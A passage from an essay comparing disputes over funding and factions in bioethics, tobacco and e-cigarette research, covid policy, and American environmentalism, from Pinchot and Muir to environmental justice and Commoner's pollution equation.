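Defenders of paid advice gave different reasons. Evan DeRenzo, who charged a drug company by the hour, told Elliott that "objectivity is a myth". Thomas Donaldson of the Wharton School compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, who take their clients' money but need a reputation for honesty. Elliott replied that an inspector can check an accountant's figures, but nobody can tell whether an ethicist changed her mind for good reasons or for money. According to First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*, Caplan compared corporate funding to magazine advertising and said the main problem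 was that there was too little of it.

MacDougall (2013), in *Industry Funding and Partiality in Bioethics*, argued more carefully that a ban on industry money would exclude some voices and settle without argument whether bioethicists are more like judges or lawyers. A judge may not take money from either party, but a lawyer may take it from the party she represents. Bioethicists have never agreed which they resemble, and some say openly that they should take the side of the poor. Jocelyn Downie, a Canadian health law scholar, answered that people who take a side out of conviction differ from those who take it for money. MacDougall agreed but doubted that a rule could separate the two groups, since some bioethicists look for companies that already share their opinions.

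The clearest sign of pressure on the whole profession came in 2002. Two American bioethics societies had set up a task force on paid advice to companies, and its report, Brody, Dubbler and colleagues' *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (2002), approved of the practice. Elliott pointed out in the London Review of Books that eight of the ten members had done such work and had declined to name the companies or say how much they were paid. People with a financial interest were writing the profession's rules, but the societies did not endorse the report.

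In the same essay Elliott said that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised the industry paying for it. His *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (2005) gave examples of company-funded work, including a Lilly-funded article on recruiting homeless people for research. Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics* replied that medical schools depend so heavily on drug companies that no bioethicist who works in one, including Elliott, has clean money. If so, it is hard to compare industry-funded bioethicists with unfunded colleagues. The evidence shows that companies influenced which bioethicists gained money and posts, but it is much weaker on whether they changed what those bioethicists thought.

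### Tobacco researchers and e-cigarettes

Tobacco researchers agree that smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year and that the number should fall. They disagree bitterly about e-cigarettes, which heat a liquid containing nicotine without burning tobacco. Some mainly want adult smokers to switch to e-cigarettes, while others mainly want to keep young people from using nicotine at all. Kenneth Warner of the University of Michigan told the university's news service, in an interview reproduced by Medical Brief, that he had not seen such a divisive issue in 45 years in the field.

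In 2021 Warner and 14 other past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the field's main scientific society, published *Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes*. They argued that American health organisations, journalists and legislators had focused so much on teenagers that most smokers now thought vaping was at least as dangerous as smoking. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, had concluded that vaping was probably far less dangerous. The past presidents also warned that rules meant to stop teenagers vaping could discourage adults from using e-cigarettes to quit smoking.

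Stanton Glantz, a retired professor at the University of California, San Francisco, was among the critics. Glantz (2021), in *An unbalanced consideration of the risks and benefits of e-cigarettes*, endorsed a reply by Jonathan Samet and Jessica Barrington-Trimis, who said the past presidents had chosen evidence selectively and played down the danger of addiction. In their view, the important question is what happens when every convenience store sells e-cigarettes, and trials that hand them out in a clinic do not answer it.

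Glantz's own analysis of 64 papers found that, in trials, smokers who received free e-cigarettes were about 1.6 times as likely to quit as those who received conventional treatment. In studies of smokers in ordinary life, e-cigarette users overall were no more likely to quit than other smokers. Daily users had about 1.5 times the odds of quitting, and less frequent users had only half the odds. But daily users may have been the people most determined to stop, so these figures do not show the effect of vaping itself. Glantz concluded that e-cigarettes should not be ordinary consumer goods but might be worth considering as a prescription treatment.

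Many tobacco companies sell e-cigarettes or similar products, so they have a reason to support the case for switching. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The WHO told governments not to work with the foundation, and the deans of 17 North American schools of public health refused its money. A later analysis of the foundation's activities found marked similarities to the industry's older methods, such as obscuring its role in research and paying third parties who attacked scientists whose work was unwelcome.

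Philip Morris International ended the agreement in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million, and the foundation later renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. The foundation is close to a case of capture, although it had no earlier programme for the company to change. The schools that refused the foundation's money show that the company did not capture the field.

Several researchers have counted how often authors with industry ties reach conclusions favourable to e-cigarettes. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* (2018) and *The fallacy of science is science* cover papers on e-cigarettes. A third count covers 826 articles published between 1992 and 2016 on reducing harm from tobacco.

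| Papers counted | Tie to industry | Association with a favourable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 826 articles on reducing harm from tobacco | Tobacco companies | Odds 59 times as high |
| | E-cigarette companies | Odds 21 times as high |
| | Drug companies | Odds 2.2 times as high |
| *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* | Any declared conflict | 2.2 times as likely |
| | Drug companies | 1.6 times as likely |
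| *The fallacy of science is science* | Tobacco companies | Odds 30 times as high |
| | Drug companies | Odds 2.9 times as high |

Odds exaggerate differences in likelihood. If 40% of papers without a conflict were favourable, odds 30 times as high would mean about 95% of papers with tobacco money were. That is still a very large difference, but only 23 papers had tobacco ties, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. In the 2018 study, by contrast, when the researchers separated companies by type, only ties to drug companies showed an association.

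The results for drug companies are odd, because these companies sell nicotine gum and other treatments that compete with e-cigarettes. If money bought conclusions, their researchers should be against vaping. A more likely explanation is that people who treat smokers often work with drug companies and also tend to favour anything that helps patients quit. *The fallacy of science is science* found a similar association with nationality, with papers from England having 2.4 times the odds of a favourable result. Such selection and national opinion could explain the smaller associations, but they are less convincing as explanations for the larger association with tobacco money.

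*New image, same tactics* (2024) cites a review of trials sponsored by the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs. The review found that the sponsors had reported or properly declared only 46% of the outcomes they had said in advance they would measure.

The other side also has a wealthy patron. In 2019 Bloomberg Philanthropies promised $160 million for a campaign against youth vaping, with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids as a leading partner. That organisation already put children first, so the gift seems to support an existing priority. The same test still applies, and it would be useful to know whether researchers funded by Bloomberg ever report that e-cigarettes help smokers.

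Since 2021 the evidence from trials has grown stronger. On 30 July 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Nicotine e-cigarettes for cigarette smoking cessation*, in which 24 specialists convened by the nicotine society advise American doctors to discuss e-cigarettes with adult patients who smoke. They relied partly on a review of more than 100 studies with about 30,000 smokers, in which people were more likely to quit with e-cigarettes than with nicotine patches or gum. The society takes no tobacco money, according to HealthDay's *Panel offers first guidelines for using e-cigarettes to help smokers quit* (2026).

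They also dealt with a 2019 outbreak of lung injuries, which Samet and Barrington-Trimis had cited as a warning about vaping. According to the University of Maryland School of Medicine's *Benefits of Smoking Cessation Far Outweigh Risks of E-Cigarettes*, investigators traced the outbreak to illicit cannabis products. The share of American high-school students who vape fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024. Campaigners for young people can credit this fall to the restrictions they asked for, while their opponents can say it shows that the danger was temporary.

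The split continues, and the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association still advise smokers to avoid e-cigarettes. The magazine Filter, which has received grants from tobacco companies, says in *Can the US Tobacco Control Debate Ever Find Common Ground?* that the two sides cannot agree on what they are trying to achieve. Better trials can show how many adults quit smoking, but they can't settle how many new teenage users would be acceptable in return.

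### The President's Council on Bioethics

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on stem cells from human embryos and announced a new bioethics council to replace President Clinton's commission. Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, chaired the council. He opposed human cloning and thought widespread disgust at it could express wisdom. Bush ordered the council to inquire into the "human and moral significance" of new biology and did not require its members to agree. This gave official standing to the questions about ends that, in Evans's account, the federal commissions of the 1970s had pushed aside.

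Many of the 18 members were conservatives who distrusted the bioethics profession. One of them, Francis Fukuyama, had written that a professional bioethicist could usually be relied on to take the most permissive position in the room. But the council also included liberals and laboratory scientists, and Kass invited outsiders such as Elliott, the critic of drug company money, who spoke in September 2002 about medicines that lift people's mood (President's Council on Bioethics, *Happiness and Sadness*, transcript, 2002).

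The council's first report, in July 2002, was on cloning. All the members opposed cloning to produce children. On cloning embryos for research, ten wanted a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to allow the work under regulation. The report included the minority's arguments alongside the majority's.

In February 2004 the White House dropped two of the seven, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the theologian William May, and appointed three new members. Blackburn said she had lost her place because she disagreed with the administration, and more than 170 bioethicists signed a letter of protest. Kass denied that politics had played a part and said nobody knew how the new members would judge the council's future subjects. But one of them, the political scientist Diana Schaub, had already described the destruction of embryos for research as evil.

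These dismissals fit the test for capture by appointment, though not perfectly. Other members of the minority, including the geneticist Janet Rowley, kept their seats and went on objecting. The council also had little effect on Bush's stem cell policy, the decision that mattered most to him, because he had set it before the council met, and Congress never passed the moratorium. Most bioethicists outside the council did not adopt Kass's approach, so the government had captured at most its own advisory body.

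President Obama relaxed the stem cell limits in March 2009 and dissolved the council that June. His spokesman said its successor would offer practical policy options, which is close to the kind of advice Evans thinks officials have wanted since the 1970s. The new commission, under the political theorist Amy Gutmann, stopped work when Obama left office in 2017, and President Trump did not replace it in his first term. Kass's side kept some institutions after losing the council. *The New Atlantis*, a journal founded in 2003 by people close to the council, still publishes on its subjects. Former council staff continue to argue for its views at universities and research institutes.

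### Two declarations on covid-19

On 4 October 2020 three health researchers, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, signed the Great Barrington Declaration, which they had written at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market organisation in Massachusetts. They argued that lockdowns were damaging education, mental health and other medical care, especially for poorer people. They proposed "focused protection", under which old and vulnerable people would receive special protection while everyone else resumed normal life and built up immunity through infection.

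Ten days later other researchers replied in *The Lancet*. Their John Snow Memorandum called the plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". Nobody knew how long immunity lasted, and in some regions the vulnerable made up as much as 30% of the population. The signatories thought it was impossible to isolate so many people while the virus spread freely.

Both sides wanted to reduce harm from the pandemic, but they defined the problem differently. The Great Barrington side focused on the damage done by restrictions, while its opponents mainly feared the effects of uncontrolled infection. Vaccines arrived within about two months, which made postponing infections more valuable. Later evidence that long school closures had set children back gave the Great Barrington side some support. No country tried focused protection in full, so that side's main claim remains untested.

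The leaders of American science rejected the declaration at once. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called the scientists who wrote it "fringe epidemiologists" in an email that October and asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. But Trump's health secretary met with them the day after they signed it, and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, sought their advice. Bhattacharya later joined a lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to suppress views like his. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

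After Trump won the next election, he chose Bhattacharya to run the NIH. The Senate confirmed him 53 to 47 in March 2025. That June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines and made Kulldorff one of their replacements. With Kulldorff as chair, the committee stopped recommending covid vaccines to every adult and left the choice to individuals. In February 2026 Bhattacharya also became acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

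The second Trump administration changed what researchers study. By June 2025 the NIH had ended about 2,100 grants worth some $9.5 billion, according to NIH employees who protested in a "Bethesda Declaration" modelled on Bhattacharya's Great Barrington Declaration. The cancelled work included research on covid and on why people refuse vaccines. Many of the cancellations came before Bhattacharya took office, so the administration's wider aims explain them better than the Great Barrington Declaration does. Bhattacharya replied that the employees had misunderstood the agency's policies, but that respectful dissent was good for science.

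Bhattacharya's own opinions are easier to see in the NIH's plans for future pandemics. In November 2025 he and his deputy argued for abandoning much of the traditional preparation, such as collecting and studying dangerous viruses, and for improving the population's general health instead. A few months later *Nature* reported that the NIH's infectious disease institute had told staff to remove references to pandemic preparedness from its website. This is evidence of capture through funding, because researchers who depend on the institute now have a reason to choose other subjects, but it does not show that they have come to agree with him. The change also followed an election rather than a new finding about focused protection.

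### How long the advantages lasted

| Patron | What it changed | How long the advantage lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and biotechnology companies | Which bioethicists received money and company posts | At the boards Brian studied, until a merger or a change of managers |
| Philip Morris International | Created a large funder for research on switching from cigarettes | About six years, though the final payment lasts longer |
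| Bush administration | Gave questions about ends an official forum and chose who sat on it | Nearly eight years |
| Second Trump administration | Gave authors of the Great Barrington Declaration power over research money and vaccine advice | From 2025, under a presidency that ends in January 2029 |

Government posts brought wider powers than company money did, but the posts depended on elections. Obama could dissolve Kass's council without refuting its reports, and a later president could replace Bhattacharya as easily. Reversing the NIH's grant cancellations is harder, because laboratories dismiss staff and long studies lose participants.

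Company money created problems for the researchers it was meant to help. Those who favoured e-cigarettes because of the evidence had to explain that they were not working for the tobacco industry. Their strongest endorsement from American specialists came in 2026, three years after Philip Morris International last paid the foundation.

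## Environmentalism: resources, wilderness and polluted neighbourhoods

The forester Gifford Pinchot, like Jay Bhattacharya a century later, owed much of his power to a president. But he and his rivals also persuaded Congress to pass laws, and the agencies that carry out those laws still manage most of America's public forests and parks. Environmental justice campaigners, who challenged the whole environmental movement in 1990, won their main federal gains by presidential order and lost them in 2025.

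### Pinchot's resources and Muir's wilderness

Pinchot ran the federal forestry office from 1898 to 1910. He thought the country's main problem was waste, and he wanted conservation to bring "the greatest good to the greatest number for the longest time" (Banzhaf, 2023, *Conservation and Preservation*). He considered it wasteful both to strip a forest bare and to leave a useful river alone. For a conference of state governors that Pinchot organised in 1908, experts calculated that people used only a sixth of the rain and snow that fell on the United States, and recommended dams to capture more. Pinchot also blamed monopolies for keeping natural wealth from the public, and wanted trained government officials to manage it.

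John Muir, a naturalist and writer who founded the Sierra Club in 1892, thought the problem was the belief that the world was made for people to use. He wrote that rattlesnakes are "good for themselves". He also thought wilderness was the clearest path to God, so he believed that managing it for timber or water would destroy what made it valuable. He wanted the law to keep some land wild and citizens' clubs to defend it.

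The two men's tastes were closer than this suggests. The Grand Canyon left Pinchot "awe-struck and silent", and Muir often conceded that the country needed forestry. Banzhaf, drawing on earlier work by Meyer, argues that they differed mainly over politics. Pinchot considered love of scenery a private feeling that officials should not weigh against public needs, while Muir wanted to exempt some places from calculations of public need.

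### The fight over Hetch Hetchy

After the earthquake and fire of 1906, San Francisco asked the federal government for permission to dam the Hetch Hetchy Valley, about 150 miles away in Yosemite National Park. The Interior Department agreed in 1908, but opponents appealed to Congress. Pinchot testified that legislators should compare the advantage of leaving the valley alone with the benefit to the city, and called the city's need "overwhelming".

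Muir (1912), in *Dam Hetch Hetchy!*, answered that "everybody needs beauty as well as bread" and compared building the dam to flooding a cathedral. He also objected on practical grounds that the city could get equally pure water from a dozen other places and wanted this one because it was cheap.

The Sierra Club's secretary, William Colby, asked Pinchot for help, and Pinchot politely refused. According to the National Park Service's *National Parks*, about 13,000 tourists visited Yosemite in 1908 and only a few hundred hiked into the country around Hetch Hetchy, while San Francisco had 500,000 residents who needed water. To attract more visitors, Muir and others agreed to a road into Hetch Hetchy, and some of his allies also wanted a large hotel there.

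Some supporters of the dam cared little about either man's idea of nature. Gray, in *National Park Service Act (1916)*, notes that they included progressives who wanted cities to control their own water and electricity. Opinion also depended on who would drink the water. In petitions from the National Archives' *Hetch Hetchy Environmental Debates*, women's clubs in San Francisco supported the dam, while those in Massachusetts opposed it. The Senate approved the dam by 43 votes to 25 in December 1913, and President Woodrow Wilson signed the bill that month, a year before Muir died.

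### What each side obtained

| | Pinchot's side | Muir's side |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Waste and monopoly of natural resources | Commercial use of land that has value of its own |
| Remedy | Experts manage land for lasting use | Law keeps some land out of industry's reach |
| Main laws | Forest reserves act (1897), Transfer Act (1905) | Yosemite Act (1890), National Park Service Act (1916) |
| Agency | Forest Service | National Park Service |
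| Commercial allies | Loggers, miners and ranchers | Railway companies |

Pinchot won first, when Congress moved the federal forest reserves to his office in 1905. The office became the Forest Service, and by 1908 it had 1,500 staff and 150 million acres, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Centennial Mini-Histories of the Forest Service*. Businesses that used the reserves had supported the move because the previous managers were slow to issue permits. Pinchot had also pleased ranchers by favouring controlled grazing. But a few months after the transfer he started charging ranchers for grazing that had been free, which suggests that these interests had not captured his agency. The ranchers rebelled, and in 1907 Congress stopped the president from creating new reserves in six western states without its consent.

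Muir's allies failed to save the Hetch Hetchy valley, but they did win a separate agency for the national parks. J. Horace McFarland, who led the American Civic Association, broke with Pinchot over Hetch Hetchy and campaigned for the new agency. Pinchot thought it a "needless duplication of effort", since the Forest Service could run the parks. McFarland replied that a forest was "the nation's woodlot" and a park "the nation's playground", and that an agency devoted to forests would neglect parks. The National Park Service's *Preserving Nature in the National Parks* reports that the campaign's leaders then publicly accepted some grazing in the parks to win votes from ranching districts, though they privately opposed it.

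They also changed their arguments. McFarland and others now said that beautiful scenery made workers more efficient and kept tourists' money in America. Railway companies, which earned fares from those tourists, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars advertising the parks. But McFarland had already used the tourism argument in 1906 to defend Niagara Falls, five years before railway executives met officials at the first national parks conference. He seems to have chosen it because it worked. The argument had a drawback for anyone who shared Muir's original aim, because the new agency set out to fill the parks with roads, hotels and visitors.

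### A quarrel that may not have happened

Miller (2000), in *What Happened in the Rainier Grand's Lobby?*, checked the sources for a famous story about how Muir and Pinchot fell out. He found "no incontrovertible evidence that it ever happened", in a passage quoted by the Sierra Club's *Gifford Pinchot*, though he allows that some confrontation may have taken place. In the story, which Banzhaf repeats, Pinchot supported letting sheep graze on federal land in 1897, and Muir, who called sheep "hoofed locusts", told him, "I don't want anything more to do with you." The story comes from a 1945 biography of Muir, which sets it in a Seattle hotel.

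In *Natural Rivals* (2019), the writer John Clayton goes further and argues that Muir and Pinchot jointly created America's public lands. Both toured the western forests with a national commission in 1896, where they fished together and once talked until midnight by a campfire at the Grand Canyon. The commission recommended federal protection for more than 21 million acres. Mining and logging companies and western states attacked the plan. According to *Frenemies John Muir and Gifford Pinchot* (Humanities, 2020), Pinchot lobbied Congress for it and Muir defended it in magazines. Muir even wrote that the government wanted to make its forests useful to miners, farmers and lumbermen "forever".

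Banzhaf describes the same commission as divided, with members soon working against one another. The two accounts are compatible, because Muir and Pinchot could agree that the government should keep the forests but disagree about what to do with them. Clayton may overstate their friendship. He imagines the two men coming to respect each other's ideas at Lake McDonald in Montana, but he admits that nobody recorded what they discussed there, according to National Parks Traveler's review of his book, *Natural Rivals* (2019).

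The two sides cooperated while logging and mining companies threatened the forests, fought when both wanted the same valley for different purposes, and afterwards each had its own agency. The land Pinchot kept for use later served Muir's cause too, since Congress protected large parts of the national forests as wilderness from 1964 onwards. The mistaken story that the two sides broke apart in a hotel lobby in 1897 misleads anyone who wants to learn from the split, because it suggests that they could achieve nothing together. Scott Aaronson's remark that the two AI communities "despise each other" could become a similar legend, although in most of their published papers each side ignores the other.

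### The letters of 1990

Pinchot's and Muir's definitions largely left out people who lived beside a smelter or a waste dump. In 1987 a study for the United Church of Christ found that race was the best predictor of which American neighbourhoods had toxic waste sites. Richard Moore, who ran an Albuquerque community group called the SouthWest Organizing Project, asked the organisers of Earth Day to include uranium mining and polluted groundwater. They told him these issues were not relevant, High Country News reports.

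In January 1990 the Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project (a New Orleans housing group) and several black civil rights leaders wrote to eight large environmental organisations. Moore's group followed in March with a letter to the "Group of Ten", the national organisations that dominated environmental lobbying in Washington. About 100 community leaders, clergy and academics signed it.

The Southwest Organizing Project (1990) made three main charges. The organisations had hardly any people of colour in senior posts. They took money from companies such as Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management, some of them known polluters. And they neglected poisoned communities while harming others in the name of conservation. For example, the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument in New Mexico that included 13,000 acres of ancestral land of the Pueblo of Acoma.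 Other groups had opposed sheep grazing by a successful Hispanic cooperative in one of the poorest parts of the country. Conservationists repeating Muir's old complaint about sheep were now in conflict with people who had little else to live on.

The signatories asked the organisations to stop working and raising funds in communities of colour within 60 days. The organisations could resume work once people from those communities made up 35–40% of their staff.

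Outside data supported the charge about staff. Paul Ruffins, a black environmentalist and editor, cited a 1988 survey of eleven environmental organisations, which found that six board members and 1.8% of professional staff were from minorities. The Wilderness Society told the Los Angeles Times that five of its 130 professionals were from minorities (*Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*).

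The charge about corporate money was harder to establish. The signatories named donors but did not show that any organisation had changed its position for them. Later events partly fit their suspicion. In 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) joined BP, DuPont and General Electric, all on the 1990 list, in a campaign for a national market in carbon emissions. Many environmental justice groups opposed such markets because a factory could buy permits and keep polluting the surrounding neighbourhood. But the Environmental Defense Fund had promoted emissions trading since the 1980s, so these companies were supporting a position it already held.

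### The replies

AlterNet's *Greens Get Real* (2000) reports that the organisations admitted hiring few people of colour but denied racist motives and blamed a shortage of applicants. Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's director, said that people from minorities rarely applied for its professional jobs. He weakened this defence by describing a Chevron conference where he had noticed how many of the oil company's environmental managers came from minorities. A recruiter who worked for several of the organisations blamed their below-market salaries and their expectation that applicants would have volunteered in the movement first.

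Ruffins accepted most of the criticism but not the demand to withdraw from minority communities. He thought the movement's priorities had done the worst damage. Environmentalists had won stricter rules for waste disposal, and companies had responded by moving waste from richer places to poor black areas of the South.

Better hiring could not settle the whole dispute. Twenty years later, Michael Leon Guerrero wrote in a comment, *Letter of intent*, that environmentalists had misread the letters as a request for inclusion, when the signatories had wanted them to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice. An organisation could therefore meet the staffing target and still reject the signatories' definition of the problem. Some people openly rejected it, including a Sierra Club board member who, trembling with anger, accused Fischer of trying to turn a conservation group into "a social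 welfare organization".

### A summit and an executive order

In October 1991, about 650 people attended the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington. They adopted 17 principles of environmental justice. The first affirms the sacredness of the Earth and the interdependence of all species, ideas Muir could have accepted. In others, they demanded safe workplaces, an end to the production of toxic substances, and an equal part in decisions for the people affected.

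Fischer and John Adams, the director of NRDC, went on stage, listened to criticism for three hours and then had three minutes to answer. Fischer promised to make environmental justice "an integral part" of the Sierra Club, and the next year he called for a "friendly takeover" of the club by people of color.

The movement soon gained influence in the White House. Benjamin Chavis, who had led the United Church of Christ study, and the sociologist Robert Bullard advised Bill Clinton's transition team. In February 1994 Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, which directed federal agencies to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of their work on the health and environment of minority and low-income people. But the order did not give anyone the right to sue if an agency ignored it.

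Campaigners also tried using the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including the state agencies that issue pollution permits. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published guidance on handling complaints about these permits. State regulators and businesses objected that it would hold back development, and Congress barred the EPA from taking new complaints while it rewrote the guidance, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2000) explained. Older complaints moved slowly. Residents of Flint, Michigan, complained in 1992 about how the state had approved a wood-burning power station, and the EPA did not find discrimination until January 2017.

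### How much the large organisations changed

Several counts of staff and board members give a rough picture of diversity in environmental organizations. *The State of Diversity in Environmental Organizations* (Taylor, 2014) surveyed conservation groups, public agencies and foundations for Green 2.0, a campaign for diversity in the movement. Green 2.0 has since collected figures every year. *Green Funders Still Won't Share Diversity Data, Even Anonymously* (2021) and Philanthropy News Digest report some of them.

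| Year | Organisations counted | People of colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Eleven non-profits | 1.8% of professional staff |
| 2014 | 191 conservation groups, 74 public agencies, 28 foundations | At most 16% of staff or boards; under 12% of leaders |
| 2021 | Non-profits that had reported every year since 2017 | About 30% of staff, 26% of senior staff and 32% of board members |
| 2022 | 64 non-profits | 36.5% of full-time staff |

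These counts somewhat exaggerate the recent rise. Taylor included many small conservation groups, which she found were less diverse than large ones, while Green 2.0 depends on organisations that agree to publish their figures. Still, the change was clearly large, and much of it apparently came more than 20 years after the letters. The conservation groups Taylor studied had hired 493 people in the previous three years, and only 12.8% of them came from minorities, compared with 38% of the population. The Sierra Club and Earthjustice, both part of the movement's establishment, helped pay for her unflattering report.

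After that rise, the share of full-time staff of colour fell by 9% between 2023 and 2024, the first decline Green 2.0 (2024) had recorded. The decline came before President Trump returned to office, so his orders against diversity programmes cannot explain it.

Funding shifted towards environmental justice less than staffing did. Fischer wanted environmental justice to be the Sierra Club's primary goal in its second century. By 2010 the club had an environmental justice programme with 12 organisers, more than any comparable organisation, but the programme's budget of about $1 million was little more than 1% of the club's revenue. In 2020 researchers at The New School in New York examined $1.34 billion in grants from twelve large environmental foundations and found that about 1% had gone to environmental justice groups.

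Taylor also found that few organisations worked with minority or low-income groups, though they often worked with one another. Some collaborations succeeded. In 1990 NRDC joined a lawsuit against a toxic waste incinerator planned for Vernon, near Los Angeles, and the company abandoned the project the following year. In 2019 NRDC, the Sierra Club and other national organisations signed a climate platform they wrote with environmental justice groups. Some of its ideas reappeared in President Biden's promise that disadvantaged communities would receive 40% of the benefits of certain federal environmental spending.

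Working with a community was difficult when its members disagreed. In 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council symbolically banned the Sierra Club and NRDC from Hopi land, because their campaigns had helped close a power station that bought the tribe's coal. Yet many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the Sierra Club had lost about 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, and that some insiders blamed its embrace of wider social causes. The board member who feared a "social welfare organization" could now cite the club's finances as evidence. But many of the 2019 supporters had signed up in alarm at Trump's first presidency, and some would probably have left whatever the club did.

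### The order's end in 2025

Clinton's order lasted almost 31 years, through George W. Bush's presidency and Trump's first term. On 21 January 2025, the day after he returned to office, Trump revoked it as part of a wider attack on diversity policies. He had already cancelled Biden's orders on environmental justice. The EPA then closed its environmental justice offices and terminated hundreds of grants, and in July Congress withdrew unspent money from a $3 billion programme it had created in 2022 for polluted communities. That December the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices that have unequal effects without intent to discriminate.

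Charities without federal money also felt the pressure. ProPublica found that many charities had toned down language about diversity in their mission statements, and about half of those charities reported no government funding.

The Civil Rights Act still forbids intentional discrimination, and several states have stronger rules. Under a 2020 law, New Jersey must refuse permits for new incinerators, power plants and certain other facilities if they would add to an already unequal burden of pollution, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest. New York has a similar law, and California reserves part of its carbon-market revenue for disadvantaged communities. A president cannot revoke these laws alone. Pinchot's and McFarland's agencies had the same protection, because only Congress could abolish them. But the fate of the 2022 grants shows that a federal law does not protect a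 programme if Congress is willing to withdraw its funding.

### Persuasion, embarrassment, a common opponent or money

The large organisations first responded mainly out of embarrassment. Public criticism succeeded at the club partly because Fischer already agreed with it. Before the letter arrived, he had been trying to persuade his board to fund communities fighting toxic waste, and had met resistance. His first reaction to the letter was "irritation and resentment", but he soon saw it as "a tool to fan the flame". The club hired its first environmental justice organiser in 1992.

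Environmental organisations also had self-interested reasons to diversify. The Los Angeles Times warned in 1990 that those with all-white staffs could lose foundation grants to their smaller critics. Ruffins pointed out that industry groups were hiring minority spokespeople to argue that environmental rules discriminated against the poor, and that this tactic would keep working as long as the movement looked so white.

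There was some persuasion as well. Frances Beinecke, then NRDC's president, told High Country News in 2010 that her organisation had found the complaints legitimate, and it added environmental justice to its mission statement. But she was describing her own organisation's conduct twenty years later, and nine of the ten organisations gave the magazine similarly favourable accounts of themselves. Earthjustice's president, Trip Van Noppen, was more cautious and said the changes had many causes besides the letter.

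A common opponent explains the joint campaigns better than it explains the changes in hiring. In Vernon, residents and NRDC's lawyers wanted to stop the same incinerator and did not need to agree about wilderness first. Muir and Pinchot had likewise worked together while loggers and miners threatened the forests. New money explains the early years least, because most of it came much later. In 2020 Jeff Bezos's Earth Fund gave $43 million to each of three funds that support climate and environmental justice groups, and $100 million to each of five large environmental organisations, including NRDC and the Environmental Defense Fund.

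## Ecologists on population, technology and the value of nature

The disputes over Hetch Hetchy and polluted neighbourhoods mostly involved campaigners and officials. Ecologists have also had two long quarrels among themselves, in scientific journals and popular books. In the early 1970s they disagreed about what was causing environmental damage, and in the 2010s about why people should protect nature. Neither quarrel ended in agreement, so they are a good test of whether people must agree in order to cooperate.

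### Too many people or the wrong technology

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which blamed population growth for problems ranging from famine to smog. The book had sold more than 2 million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, and Ehrlich appeared more than 20 times on the *Tonight Show*.

Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, thought Ehrlich was wrong about the cause. According to Time's review of his book *The Closing Circle* (1971), the American population had grown by 42% since 1946, while pollution had grown by as much as 2,000%. Commoner blamed technologies that industry had adopted after the war, such as detergents in place of soap and throwaway bottles in place of returnable ones. In his talks he often assigned technology 95% of the blame.

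John Holdren, then a doctoral student at Stanford and later President Obama's science adviser, wrote a rebuttal with Ehrlich. In *Impact of Population Growth*, Ehrlich and Holdren (1971) called population control "necessary but not alone sufficient". They argued that damage can grow faster than population. For example, as a country uses up its richest ores, miners must dig deeper and use more energy for each ton. Similarly, a lake might be able to break down the sewage of 500 people but not of 505.

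### The formula and a worked example

Commoner and two colleagues published this equation in April 1971:

pollution = population × (goods ÷ population) × (pollution ÷ goods)

Population and goods cancel out on the right-hand side, which leaves pollution equal to pollution, so the equation is true whatever the numbers are. Later that year, in a critique of *The Closing Circle*, Ehrlich and Holdren shortened it to I = P × A × T, where I is impact, P is population, A is affluence (goods per person) and T is technology (impact per unit of goods).

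Commoner applied the equation to nitrogen fertiliser in *The Environmental Cost of Economic Growth* (1972). Crops absorb only part of the nitrogen that farmers spread, and much of the rest washes into rivers and wells.

| Factor | 1949 | 1968 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 149.3 million | 199.8 million | 1.34 |
| Crop output per 10 million people (index units) | 5.43 | 6.00 | 1.11 |
| Nitrogen per unit of crop output | 11,284 tons | 57,008 tons | 5.05 |
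| Total nitrogen | 0.91 million tons | 6.84 million tons | 7.48 |

The three ratios multiply to about 7.5, so nitrogen use rose by almost 650%. It is harder to divide that increase among the three factors, because each one multiplies the effects of the others. For example, farmers in 1968 used five times as much nitrogen as before to grow the food each extra person needed. Four ways of calculating each factor's share give different answers.

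| Method | Population | Affluence | Technology | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let only this factor change | 5% | 2% | 62% | 69% |
| Keep only this factor at its 1949 level | 29% | 11% | 93% | 133% |
| Add up the three percentage increases | 8% | 2% | 90% | 100% |
| Use logarithms | 15% | 5% | 80% | 100% |

If only the population had changed, nitrogen use would have risen by 34%, about 5% of the actual rise. If everything except the population had changed, use would have reached 5.6 times its 1949 level instead of 7.5 times, so 29% of the rise would not have happened. The shares in each of the first two rows do not add up to 100% because some of the increase needed two or three factors to change together. The first method leaves out this joint part, and the second counts it more than once.

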